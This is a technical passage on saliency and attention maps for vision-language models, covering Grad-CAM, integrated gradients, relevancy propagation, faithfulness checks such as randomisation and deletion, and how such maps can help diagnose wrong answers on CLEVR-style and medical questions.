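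The model's accuracy depends much more on the multipliers than on the shifts. When Perez and colleagues replaced the multipliers with their averages over the training set, accuracy fell by 65.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 when they did the same to the shifts. But the multipliers don't specify positions in the image, so they can't be drawn over it. Grad-CAM can produce a map by combining each channel's importance for an answer with the places where that channel is active.

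FiLM repeats the scaling and shifting in four blocks, each with its own multipliers and shifts. *CLOSURE* (2019) writes the calculation in one block as

h_out = ReLU(h_in + γ h̃ + β)

where h_in is the block's input and h̃ is the result of passing that input through the block's convolutions. The fourth block therefore adds to the third block's output instead of replacing it, and maps from the two blocks will have a lot in common.

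Features leaving the third block still pass through a convolution that mixes neighbouring positions, and the question can rescale them once more. Features leaving the fourth block go to the classifier, which turns them into 512 channels and keeps only the highest value in each channel across all positions. A position that supplies none of those 512 values has a gradient of 0, but Grad-CAM may still highlight that position because it averages the gradients over the whole grid.

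Perez and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting where the 512 values came from. In their examples, the values came mostly from the object that the answer referred to, or from all the objects in the question. The locations matched the relevant objects less well in an example where the model answered incorrectly.

The multipliers also become more selective from block to block. One channel in the first block seemed to respond to grey and brown, while one in the last block seemed to respond to position, such as front or back. There is only weak evidence that the third block finds objects and the fourth relates them. A version of FiLM trained without question input to the fourth block still scored 96.8%, and one trained without question input to the last two blocks scored 96.5%, compared with about 97.4% for the full model on the same questions.

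Perez and colleagues also trained a version of FiLM whose own layers could not pass information between positions, and it scored 95.3%. The pretrained network that supplied the image features had already put enough information about the surroundings into each position to make that score possible. A bright spot on the green cube could therefore reflect its colour, its place behind the ball, or both. Mouselinos and colleagues made gradient maps of FiLM's last two blocks for rearranged CLEVR scenes and found it hard to tell from them whether vision or reasoning had failed.

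### Combining gradients with attention

Transformers do have attention weights, and gradients can show which of them mattered for a given answer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that weight. They set negative results to 0 and average over the heads:

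Ā = mean over heads of max(A × ∂y/∂A, 0)

Suppose one head puts 0.8 of its weight on the ball, with a gradient of 0.1 for the answer "blue". A second head puts 0.5 on the green cube, with a gradient of −0.4, and 0.3 on the blue cube, with a gradient of 0.6. Ignoring the remaining weights, plain averaging gives 0.40 for the ball, 0.25 for the green cube and 0.15 for the blue cube. If each weight is multiplied by its gradient and negative products are set to zero before averaging, the values become 0.04, 0 and 0.09, and the blue cube moves from last place to first.

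The method then combines the layers in much the same way as rollout. It starts with the identity matrix and updates it at every layer:

R ← R + Ā R

Each image token's brightness on the map is its value in the row of R for the token that the model answers from. Some older models process the image and the question in separate streams that exchange information, and Chefer and colleagues give additional rules for these. Most of today's vision-language models put all the tokens in one sequence, so they need only the rule above.

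Like Grad-CAM, this method discards evidence against the answer, and it does so in every head of every layer. In the example, the green cube's negative contribution is removed before the heads are averaged, so displaying negative values at the end can't recover it. The easiest way to check whether the green cube supported the correct answer is to make a separate map for "green".

Dong and Crisan (2025), in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, adapted a related method, attention-guided Grad-CAM, to questions about charts. It also multiplies attention weights by positive gradients, but adds up the layers instead of multiplying them together:

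L_q = Σ_layers Σ_heads A_q × max(∂y/∂A_q, 0)

Here q is a token of the prompt. An investigator can draw a separate map for each token and each layer, or add up the maps from a range of layers.

The target y is the sum of the highest token score at each position. This suits answers of several words, but it ties the map to the tokens the model scored highest. To find out what supported "green" when the model output "blue", an investigator would have to replace y with the score of "green".

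In one of Dong and Crisan's examples, ChartGemma, a small model trained on charts, was given a bubble chart of metro systems and asked which city's system has the most stations. It answered "Beijing", although its map gave the most importance to Shanghai, the correct answer. The map doesn't show whether the model misjudged the sizes of the bubbles or failed to use the information it had picked up. No single map captured the whole process either, because the highlighted areas changed with the layer and the token. Dong and Crisan concede that interpreting the maps "can be more of an art than a science".

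The name "Grad-CAM" is used for different calculations. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) examines several methods described as Grad-CAM or similar that multiply gradients by attention directly instead of using averaged channel weights. The version in *DEX-AR* (2026) doesn't use attention weights and takes gradients with respect to the internal vectors of the image tokens. Anyone publishing a gradient map should therefore give the formula, the layer and the target.

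### Integrated gradients

All the methods so far use the gradient at the model's current state, so they can miss a feature that has already had its full effect. Suppose a score rises one for one with a feature until the feature reaches 1, and then stays flat. If the feature's value is 2, its gradient is 0, even though the score would be 1 lower without it.

Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline, such as a black image, and changing it gradually into the real one. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the total change in the feature:

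contribution = (feature value − baseline value) × average gradient

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, so the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the correct value. The contributions of all the features add up to the difference between the real image's score and the baseline's score.

The result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, completely black pixels always get a contribution of 0, because they don't change along the path. That would be a serious flaw if the question were about a black cube. The method is also slower, since a path of 50 steps requires 50 backward passes.

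### Costs and limits

Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues describe it as typically ten times more efficient than methods that cover up parts of the image one by one.

Methods that use attention weights from every layer need much more memory. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 attention heads, so a 600-token prompt produces 600 × 600 × 1,024, or about 370 million, attention weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 0.74 GB, and their gradients take up another 0.74 GB. A prompt with ten times as many tokens would need a hundred times as much memory for each. Dong and Crisan don't keep their public demonstration running because it needs a data-centre graphics card that costs about $1.80 an hour.

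Some newer models also lack full attention in most layers. *ViRA* (2026) could use only 8 of the 32 layers of Qwen3.5-9B for its attention maps. Relevancy propagation, the method of Chefer and colleagues, would need a rule for the other 24 layers to avoid gaps. Taking gradients with respect to the image tokens' vectors avoids this problem.

Low resolution also limits gradient maps. Each cell in a 14 × 14 grid over FiLM's 224 × 224 image is 16 pixels wide. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that this coarseness may be why their maps missed the thin frames of bicycles. It is a particular problem for FiLM because many of its errors involve partly hidden objects, whose visible parts may be smaller than a cell.

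Selvaraju and colleagues offer a sharper version, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse map by a detailed map of pixel gradients. But they note that pixel gradient maps look almost the same for different classes. The fine lines around an object are therefore little evidence of why the model preferred one answer to another.

Gradient maps are also harder to make for models with several image encoders, such as Cambrian, which *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) includes in its experiments. Each encoder has its own layers and may have its own grid, so a Grad-CAM map of one encoder leaves out what the others contributed. To combine several maps, an investigator has to choose a layer in each encoder and resize the grids to match. The investigator can instead take the gradients after the model has merged the encoders' features. The resulting map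 covers all the encoders, but if one of them encoded the green cube as blue, the map can't show which one.

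## Checking that the answer depended on what the map shows

Software can draw a heatmap for any answer, even if the model ignored the picture. Before using a heatmap to explain why a model said "blue", an investigator needs evidence that the answer depended on the regions the map highlights. The investigator can test the method that makes the maps by randomising the model's weights and by comparing maps with known evidence. These checks are only needed once per model. To test the map of a single answer, the investigator can delete a highlighted region or replace the whole image.

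### Randomising the weights

If a map reflects what a model has learned, replacing the learned weights with random numbers should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers. They randomized the weights layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until all the weights were random, and compared each new map with the original.

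Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when parts of the network were made random. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network was random. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, the sharper version of Grad-CAM, also stayed the same. Both kinds of map still looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, much as an edge detector does without any trained model.

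Comparing the maps by eye can miss a failure. Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by how far the feature is from its baseline, so the shapes in the picture stay visible even when the gradients are random. In one example, a bird was still visible after the weights in several blocks of the network had been randomized. Ranking the regions by absolute value also gave an order similar to the original map's. But when the ranking included plus and minus signs, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so the map no longer showed which regions counted for the answer and which counted against it.

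In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. Integrated gradients maps changed too, but they still showed the shape of the input so clearly that an analyst could have mistaken them for maps of a properly trained network.

Randomisation also exposes a weakness of raw attention maps in vision-language models. The attention weights in layer 20, for example, don't depend on any later layer, so randomising all the later layers would ruin the answer but leave the layer-20 map unchanged.

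A method could pass this check by drawing a different arbitrary pattern for every network, so passing doesn't show that it highlights the right places.

### Comparing the map with known evidence

In CLEVR, the evidence for an answer can be located from the scene file and the question's program. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used this in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* to build a test for heatmaps with 10,000 new images and about 140,000 questions. They rendered each scene a second time with the lights off and a unique colour for every object to get each object's exact pixels.

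About 40,000 of the questions concern a single object, so the evidence region is clear. For the rest, Arras and colleagues define the region in several ways. The strictest definition includes only the objects that the program's `unique` steps return, which in the running example are the red ball and the green cube. A broader one includes every object returned by any step after the initial `scene`. If a yellow cylinder also stood behind the ball, `relate` would return it, so only the broader definition would count it as evidence.

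Two scores measure how well a map matches the evidence region:

mass accuracy = (sum of map values inside the region) / (sum of all map values)

rank accuracy = share of the K brightest pixels that are inside the region, where K is the region's size in pixels

The attention weights in the earlier four-region example were 0.61 for the green cube, 0.22 for the blue cube, and 0.08 each for the ball and the wall. If each region were one pixel and the evidence were the ball and the green cube, mass accuracy would be 0.69. Rank accuracy would be 0.5, because the blue cube has a higher weight than the ball.

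Arras and colleagues tested ten methods on a Relation Network, a model that compares pairs of image positions and answered 98.2% of the single-object questions correctly. The best method was layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the answer's score back through the network in proportion to what each unit contributed. Its average mass accuracy was 0.85, compared with 0.49 for plain gradients. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with a baseline in the images' average colour, but only 0.27 with the usual black baseline.

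These results disagree with the randomisation test. Grad-CAM passed that test but was one of the two worst methods here, and Arras and colleagues suggest that averaging the gradients over the whole grid dilutes them. Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test but scored 0.58 here, higher than plain gradients. An investigator therefore needs both checks.

The scores come from correct answers only. When the answer is wrong, a poor match with the evidence region could mean that the map is unfaithful, or that it is faithful and the model relied on the wrong object. If the model said "blue" because it used the blue cube, a faithful map would score badly. The comparison can therefore validate a method on questions the model got right, but not the map of a failure. The scores also depend on the question. For plain gradients, mass accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.82 on questions about large,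 clearly visible objects. A method's average may therefore overstate how well it does on harder questions, where failures are more likely.

### Deleting the region

A deletion test removes the highlighted region, asks the question again, and compares the result with that of removing an equal region elsewhere:

effect = P(answer changes | highlighted region removed) − P(answer changes | control region removed)

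A grey rectangle anywhere in the image might disturb the model, so the test needs a control that greys out an irrelevant region. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) gives a clear example. Qwen3-VL-8B had to choose which one of four things appeared in a grid of four photographs. Its accuracy was 98% on the intact grid, 99% with an irrelevant photograph greyed out, and 25% with the relevant one greyed out, which is the score expected from guessing.

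A map fails the test if removing the control region affects the answer as much as removing the highlighted one. If neither removal changes the answer, the highlighted region was not necessary to produce it. If both removals change the answer, the model is probably reacting to the damage to the image.

Suppose the map for "blue" highlights the blue cube. An investigator could cover that cube, then uncover it and cover an equally large object that the question doesn't involve. Covering a patch of floor would be a weaker control, because it removes nothing the model is likely to use. Recording the difference between the scores for "blue" and "green" would also help, because it can shrink a lot without changing the answer.

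Removing an object can also change the correct answer. With the green cube gone, no cube is behind the ball, and a model that picks the only remaining cube will say "blue". The model's answer hasn't changed, but this doesn't show that it ignored the green cube in the original picture.

### Replacing the whole image

The simplest check is to ask the question with a blank image. If the model still answers "blue", its learned associations with the question are enough to produce that answer, and a map of the original picture may explain little about it. This doesn't prove that the model ignored the picture, because the picture and those associations could have favoured the same answer. Swapping in an unrelated scene is a useful second check, since a model may treat a blank image as a special case and refuse to answer.

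The map should also change when the picture is replaced with a blank one. A bright spot that stays in the same place can't reflect anything in the picture. Attention sinks may persist like this.

### "Attention is not explanation"

The dispute over whether attention weights can explain an answer at all began with text models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights can produce the same prediction. For example, suppose two image regions have the value 1 and a third has the value 0. Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a weighted average of 0.9, and so do weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The second set of weights makes a different region the brightest on the map but leaves the model's answer the same.

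Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights can't be set freely, because the rest of the network computes them. Finding other weights that would have worked for one input doesn't show that the actual weights were irrelevant. They trained complete models to make the same predictions as the originals with attention weights as different as possible, then used those weights to guide a simpler model. The simpler model did worse with them than with the original weights, so the original weights had captured something useful about the text. On some datasets, however, replacing learned attention with equal weights barely reduced performance, so attention could explain little there.

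Jain and Wallace's experiment shows that an attention map can't be treated as the only possible account of an answer. It doesn't show that the highlighted words had no influence. Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments show that attention can carry real information, but not that a particular map is faithful. To find out whether an answer depended on what the map shows, an investigator still needs to intervene on the model in question.

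One way to intervene on a vision-language model is to block a head's attention to the image and measure how much the score of the answer falls. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, estimate this effect for every head without rerunning the model each time:

effect ≈ Σ_j A_j (G_j − Ḡ) / (1 − Σ_j A_j)

A_j is the head's weight on image token j, G_j is the gradient of the score with respect to that weight, and Ḡ is the average gradient over all tokens, weighted by attention. The sums run over the blocked tokens. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its weight on one image token, with a gradient of 1, and 0.4 on a word, with a gradient of 0.5. Then Ḡ is 0.8, and the estimated effect of blocking the image token is 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.3. Multiplying the weight by the gradient would give 0.6, twice as much, because it doesn't account for the word taking over the blocked weight.

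Wahba and colleagues used a version of this estimate to rank heads in six models. Blocking the heads that the estimate ranked highest affected the predicted word more than blocking heads chosen by five other criteria. For the word "sheep" in one caption from LLaVA-1.5, the method kept 71 of the 1,024 heads. So an average over all the heads could consist mostly of weights that had little to do with the word.

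### Asking about one strip at a time

*AnswerMap* (2026) avoids internal weights altogether. The method cuts the image into K horizontal and K vertical strips and shows each one to the model on its own, with a yes-or-no question about whether it contains what the query describes. For each strip, the method compares the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer:

p = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

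The brightness of the cell where row i meets column j is then

M_ij = p_i(row) × p_j(column)

Each cell's score is its row's score multiplied by its column's score. If two rows score 0.9 and 0.2 and two columns score 0.3 and 0.8, the top right cell gets 0.72 and the others get 0.27, 0.16 and 0.06. An 8 × 8 map takes 16 questions, one for each row and column, while occlusion, which covers one cell at a time, takes 65 runs. The row-and-column method also works on closed models that reveal the probabilities of their first output token, and *AnswerMap* includes examples from GPT-6 Sol.

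The multiplication creates false highlights when a query matches two separate objects. If the red ball is at top left and the blue cube at bottom right, a query that matches both makes both rows and both columns bright. All four cells where they cross are then highlighted, including the one with the green cube. Relations are also hard to handle, because a strip that contains the green cube but not the ball doesn't show whether the cube is behind the ball.

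*AnswerMap* reports two tests, run mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B. In the agreement test, the model pointed to a described object, and the score was the probability that the map ranked the cell the model pointed to above a random cell. On RefCOCOg, a dataset of object descriptions, the 8 × 8 map scored 0.824, compared with 0.656 for gradient relevancy (the method of Chefer and colleagues), 0.649 for occlusion and 0.380 for attention from the best layer. Multiplying a map made with three strips in each direction by one made with five raised the score to 0.853. The score was exactly 0.5 with strips from a blank image and 0.475 with strips from another example's image, so the map's position depends on the picture.

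The agreement test mostly measures consistency. "Where is it?" and "Is it in this strip?" are nearly the same question, and a model could give consistent answers to both without using that region to answer a third question.

The deletion test is stronger evidence. It greyed out the eighth of the image where the map was brightest (8 of 64 cells), using questions the model had answered correctly. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed on TextVQA and on GQA, whose questions are about objects and relations.

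| Region removed | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap* | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Gradient relevancy | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3 | 4.2 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Random cells | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| Random cells outside every method's region | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Attention from the best layer found regions that mattered more than random ones on TextVQA, but it did no better than chance on GQA. These were raw maps with the sinks left in, so the result doesn't show how a corrected map would do. The advantage of *AnswerMap* over occlusion is smaller than it looks here. On three other models, the two methods' TextVQA results were within one percentage point of each other, so the main benefit is that the strips need a quarter as many runs.

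All of these answers were originally correct, so the table provides only limited evidence about failures. A further experiment included errors, using POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in the picture. When the model correctly said "yes", removing the map's region changed 41.0% of its answers, and removing a random region changed 1.4%. When it said "yes" to an absent object, the figures were 69.5% and 11.2%. Random deletions changed wrong "yes" answers about eight times as often as correct ones, so a test of the answer "blue" should use many control regions instead of one.

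### A trained grounder does much better

Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, got a much larger effect from masking attended regions. Their model is based on Qwen3-VL-8B and has an extra module, the visual grounder, which gathers image information for each step of the written reasoning. On V\*, the benchmark of small targets, accuracy was 83.8%. It fell by 6.1 points when random regions were masked and by 47.3 points when the regions the grounder attended to were masked.

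Zhu and colleagues report accuracy over all questions, while *AnswerMap* counts changes only among answers that were originally correct. A drop in accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5% means at least 56% of the correct answers became wrong. By this measure, the grounder's attention had about as much effect as the strip-based map had on TextVQA, and about three times as much as ordinary attention.

The most likely reason is that the grounder was trained to pick out relevant image content, while ordinary attention weights are trained only to help the model predict text. Zhu and colleagues rewarded the grounder for matching the map of a separate vision model whenever the final answer was right. The grounder's map also comes from the layer that supplies visual information to the reasoning, whereas an investigator using an ordinary model has to guess which of dozens of layers matters.

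The benchmarks also differ. Masking a small target on V\* may remove all the evidence for the answer, but a GQA question about a large object can still be answerable with an eighth of the image masked. Mask size could matter too. Zhu and colleagues masked equal numbers of regions in both conditions, but a larger mask would make the effect of masking with any informative map look larger.

The grounder result is good evidence for trusting that model's maps, but not for trusting attention maps from a model without a grounder.

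### An audit of medical models

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) audited six vision-language models that answer questions about chest X-rays: three versions of MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-RAD, Qwen3-VL-8B and the specialist model CheXagent. The audit measured overlap with boxes drawn by radiologists and with more precise outlines, as well as the effect of hiding small patches.

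The standard version of MedGemma had lower attention coverage in the correct box (0.037) than in either control, a shifted box (0.042) or a box placed far away (0.052). Averaging different groups of layers didn't help.

No method put more than 22% of a vision-language model's map inside the outlined area. Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested two ordinary X-ray classifiers as positive controls. Both beat shuffled maps on every measure, but one of them, DenseNet121, matched the outlines no better than the vision-language model MedGemma did. DenseNet121 had 20.9% of its map inside the outlines, compared with at most 21.4% for MedGemma. The brightest point fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases for DenseNet121, compared with 44 to 51% for MedGemma maps that combined gradients with attention.

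The third part is the most relevant to faithfulness. Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each image into a 16 × 16 grid for MedGemma, hid one patch at a time, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell. They then ranked the patches by this effect and by attention, and compared the two rankings on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The correlation was between −0.05 and −0.17 for the three main MedGemma versions and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL-8B. On a second set of X-rays, it was between 0.05 and 0.06 for MedGemma. The safest interpretation is that attention gave almost no indication of which patches mattered, because the correlations are close to zero and their sign varies between datasets.

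LLaVA-RAD gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was hardly any dependence on the image for its attention to match. Its positive correlation of 0.14 could still be mistaken for a pass. Comparing a model's answers with those it gives when the image is blank or missing can prevent this mistake.

CheXagent doesn't provide the attention weights needed for a map, so Sadanandan and Behzadan hid the image region a radiologist had boxed and compared the effect with that of hiding a random box of the same size. The difference was indistinguishable from zero on one dataset and large on another. A model can therefore depend on the right region in one dataset but not in another, so a check on one may not hold for the other.

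*AnswerMap* cites *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous*, a 2026 study by Song and colleagues, for the finding that faithfulness differs between inputs and that often no single attended region is necessary for the answer. If so, a benchmark average is a poor guide to one map, and the investigator has to run the deletion test on the failed question itself.

### What deletion can miss

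Deletion produces pictures unlike those the model was trained on. Arras and colleagues object that the model may behave unreliably on such pictures, so the test measures something other than the original decision. A grey rectangle could also look like an object, especially in CLEVR, where grey is one of the eight object colours.

Repeating the test with another way of removing the region shows how much the grey rectangle itself affects the answers. In the *AnswerMap* experiment on TextVQA, blurring the region changed 54.0% of answers, and covering it with grey changed 53.4%. For CheXagent, on the dataset where the radiologist's box mattered, the effect was 0.57 with grey and 0.69 with blur, so the grey rectangle wasn't causing it. With a CLEVR scene, the investigator can avoid this problem by editing the scene file and rendering a normal picture without the object.

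Deletion tests are harder to interpret when the evidence is redundant. Suppose the question is "Is there a cube?" and the scene has a green one and a blue one. Removing either cube alone leaves the answer at "yes", so testing them separately would suggest that neither mattered. Only removing both shows that the answer depended on them. The same thing can happen within one object if several patches carry the same information. Lan and Walter (2026) found in *Seeing without Looking* that removing a large share of the image tokens barely lowered models' scores on a widely used hallucination benchmark, and redundancy is one possible reason.

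Testing whether a region is sufficient, as well as whether it is necessary, partly solves this problem. The investigator shows the model only that region and checks whether its answer stays the same. *AnswerMap* does something similar with strips. For "Is there a cube?", each cube alone would pass this test. For the question about the cube behind the red ball, no single object is sufficient, so the investigator would have to show the ball and a cube together.

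A map that passes every check still shows only where the evidence was. If covering the blue cube changes the answer from "blue" to "green", the answer depended on the blue cube, but the model could have misjudged that cube's position or misapplied "behind".

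## Reading the map of a wrong answer

In the map for "blue", one cube will usually be brighter than the other. Each of the five causes makes a particular cube more likely to be the brighter one.

| Cause | Kind of failure | Cube the map probably highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the green cube's colour | Perception | Green |
| Registered green but gave the usual answer | Use | Green |
| Misjudged the positions | Perception | Blue |
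| Misapplied "behind" | Reasoning | Blue |
| Misparsed the question | Reasoning | Blue |

A map that highlights the green cube is equally consistent with the model misreading the colour and with it registering the colour correctly but then answering from habit. A map that highlights the blue cube similarly leaves open whether the error was in perception or reasoning.

The deletion test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations of a map that highlights the green cube, because the model could keep answering "blue" in either case.

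The map narrows down the possible causes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each of the five causes has a probability of 20%, and the map highlights the cube named in the table 90% of the time. If the map highlights the green cube, the probability of a reasoning failure falls from 40% to about 10%, so the investigator can largely rule out a misapplied "behind". The probability of a failure of use rises from 20% to 43%. The probability of a perception failure changes less, rising from 40% to 48%, and it would have fallen to 34% if the map had highlighted the blue cube.

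### The same weights with different contents

An attention map leaves out the region vectors v_i, so the model can produce the same map but different answers. In this example, the weights are again 0.61 for the green cube and 0.22 for the blue one, and each region's vector holds two numbers, the first for green and the second for blue. The blue cube's vector is (0, 1), and the ball and the wall have (0, 0). The table shows three runs of the model. In the last one, a later layer adds 0.5 to "blue" because most cubes in the training data were blue.

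| What happened | Green cube's vector | Output of attention | After later layers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the colour and used it | (1, 0) | (0.61, 0.22) | (0.61, 0.22) | Green |
| Misread the colour | (0, 1) | (0, 0.83) | (0, 0.83) | Blue |
| Read the colour, then followed habit | (1, 0) | (0.61, 0.22) | (0.61, 0.72) | Blue |

The attention map is the same in every row, including the one with the right answer.

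A model can misread an object's colour without any change in its attention weights. A transformer head uses a token's key vector to compute its weight, then passes on a separate value vector. Both come from the same token, but they can carry different parts of its content. Finding "the cube behind the red ball" requires the cube's shape and position, so the cube's own colour may not affect its key.

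One exception is a question that uses the doubtful attribute to pick out the object. For "What shape is the green thing behind the ball?", a head that searches by colour needs "green" in the key, so misreading the colour would probably make the cube dimmer on the map. A map is therefore better evidence about the attributes that identify an object than about the attribute the question asks for. This fits Veikherman and colleagues' finding that attention better indicated whether a model had located an object than whether it had registered the colour.

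### When a map excludes a cause

A map rules out a cause only if that cause would almost never produce it. In a simple example, a model is shown a photograph of a kitchen with a clock and asked how many minutes are left until ten. It answers wrongly, either because it misperceived the clock or because it subtracted incorrectly, and the investigator initially considers the two causes equally likely. The clock is the evidence region in both cases. The table shows the arithmetic for two sets of invented percentages.

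| Map on the clock in perception failures | Map on the clock in reasoning failures | Probability of a reasoning failure if the map is on the clock | Probability of a reasoning failure if the map is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 55% | 29% |
| 20% | 90% | 82% | 11% |

In the first row, a map that highlights the clock raises the investigator's estimate only from 50% to 55%, which hardly justifies making the map. A map that misses the clock is much stronger evidence, but only 17.5% of the wrong answers would produce one. In the second row, either result is useful.

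The two rows could describe the same model on different photographs. "Perception failure" covers both missing the clock and finding it but misreading it. Suppose the map is on the clock in 95% of misreadings and 15% of misses. If three in four perception failures are misreadings, the map is on the clock in 75% of perception failures, as in the first row. If only one in sixteen is a misreading, the figure is 20%, as in the second. The map separates missing the clock from any error made after finding it. It will be more useful on cluttered pictures with small targets, where models miss things, than on a CLEVR scene with three objects.

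Making more maps of the same answer does not solve this problem. Five independent maps highlighting the clock would raise the first row's 55% to 71%, but maps from neighbouring layers of one run tend to be similar, so they are far from independent.

### How often attention is on the evidence when the answer is wrong

The available studies group their maps by whether the answer was right, not by what caused the error, so they provide only indirect evidence about these percentages.

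In VisualCOT, a set of questions for which people had marked the evidence, Liu and colleagues found that deep layers focus on the evidence region whether the model's answer is right or wrong, a pattern they call "seeing but not believing". In one example, the map covers the right part of the picture, but the answer links the brand name "logitech" with a "nano receiver", probably because the two terms often occur together in training text. Liu and colleagues suggest that the language side of the model outweighs the image, and compare the problem to that of language models that retrieve the right document but fail to use it.

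Their main result is a set of curves averaged over many questions, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers had a map that highlighted the evidence. The evidence region may have been slightly brighter for most of the errors, or much brighter for a minority of them.

Cao and colleagues ran four models on the 191 questions of V\*, the small-target benchmark, and recorded the attention from the last prompt token in all 36 layers. They counted a target as covered in a layer if the brightest tenth of the map's grid cells covered at least half of the target's box, the map was on average at least twice as bright inside the box as across the image, and the image received at least 1% of the attention. The table gives the number of wrong answers for which the map covered every marked target.

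| Model | Errors | Each target covered in some layer | All targets covered in the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 35 | 28 (80.0%) | 27 (77.1%) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33 | 31 (93.9%) | 30 (90.9%) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 52 | 44 (84.6%) | 43 (82.7%) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 51 | 41 (80.4%) | 40 (78.4%) |

These figures are less decisive than they sound because a target needs only one good layer out of 36. If a target fits inside a single grid cell, chance alone would put that cell among the brightest tenth in one layer out of ten. If the 36 layers were independent, at least one would succeed 98% of the time. The true rate of coverage by chance must be lower, because the layers are not independent and the other two conditions exclude some cases. Repeating the count with each box moved to a random place would show how much lower.

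The same-layer count is stricter only when a question has two marked targets. Both must then pass in the same layer, but that layer can still be any of the 36. It is therefore unsurprising that the stricter count removes just one error per model, and this result doesn't address the concern about luck.

Cao and colleagues plot same-layer coverage at each depth for right and wrong answers, but they give counts only for wrong answers. Counts for correct answers would help show whether coverage differs between the two. If a model's maps covered the targets in 90% of its correct answers and 80% of its errors, coverage would be a weak sign that an answer was right, but it would not show why the errors occurred.

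The counts do put a limit on what coverage can reveal about causes. Among a model's errors,

P(cause | covered) ≤ P(cause) / P(covered)

because the errors that have this cause and a covered target can't outnumber the errors that have this cause. Say that half of Qwen3-VL-8B's errors were reasoning failures. Learning that the map covered the target could then raise the probability of a reasoning failure from 50% to 53% at the very most. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the ceiling is 62.5%. A feature that most errors share can't do much to tell them apart. A more demanding definition of coverage would apply to fewer errors and might be more informative.

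Maps may be more useful for questions about two objects, such as the one about the cube behind the red ball, than for questions about a single object. On the 54 spatial questions with both targets marked, the models made 13 to 15 errors each, and same-layer coverage ranged from 60.0% to 76.9%. At 60% coverage, the ceiling is 83%, but the real figure could be anywhere below that. These percentages are rough because each model made so few errors.

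Some of the errors with covered targets may have little to do with the image. When Cao and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen3-VL-4B changed its answer on 19.37% of the V\* questions. A preference for whichever option comes first wouldn't show up on a map of the picture.

### Sharp maps and right answers

People also judge maps by their shape, and trust an answer more when the map has one tight bright spot. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a map's shape predicts a correct answer in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They measured each map's entropy and counted its separate bright patches beyond the first. Across 3,090 pooled examples, neither measure had a detectable correlation with whether the answer was right (−0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of extra patches).

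That paper appeared in May 2026. In June, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reported the same correlations, from the same 3,090 examples and with the same code. Its authors include all seven from the May paper. The two papers describe one study, so their evidence counts only once.

Neither measure depends on where the map is bright. A tight spot on the blue cube scores the same as one on the green cube. A sink can even make a map sharper while moving it off the evidence. In the earlier example, entropy falls from 1.05 to 0.66 when a patch of bare floor takes 82% of the weight. The near-zero correlations are a good reason not to trust a map just because it is sharp, but they don't show that knowing which object it highlights is useless.

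In a second experiment, which did use location, Mann and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from LLaVA's attention maps whether its answer was right. The network's input was the maps from all 32 layers, or 18,432 numbers per question, and it reached an AUROC of 0.725. A simple classifier given one of LLaVA's hidden states, the vectors passed from layer to layer, reached 0.956. The attention classifier was at a disadvantage because its input included the position of every bright patch but no information about what was there.

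The gap between the two scores is less certain than it looks. In an appendix to the June write-up by Mann and colleagues, a linear classifier trained on the last hidden state scored only 0.620, below the attention classifier. For PaliGemma, the best hidden state scored 0.738. Hidden states can carry more information about correctness than attention does, but how much more seems to depend on the model, layer and test.

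The June write-up also reports that 15% of wrong answers had a "perfect" map, meaning one concentrated on the relevant objects, while 22% of correct answers had a scattered one. The 15% is far below the 80.0 to 93.9% that Cao and colleagues found, but the models, questions and definitions all differ. The 15% counts clean maps on the right object, while the higher figures count cases where the target was bright enough in any one of 36 layers. A claim that a model "looked at the right place" in most of its errors is therefore hard to interpret without the rule for what counts as looking.

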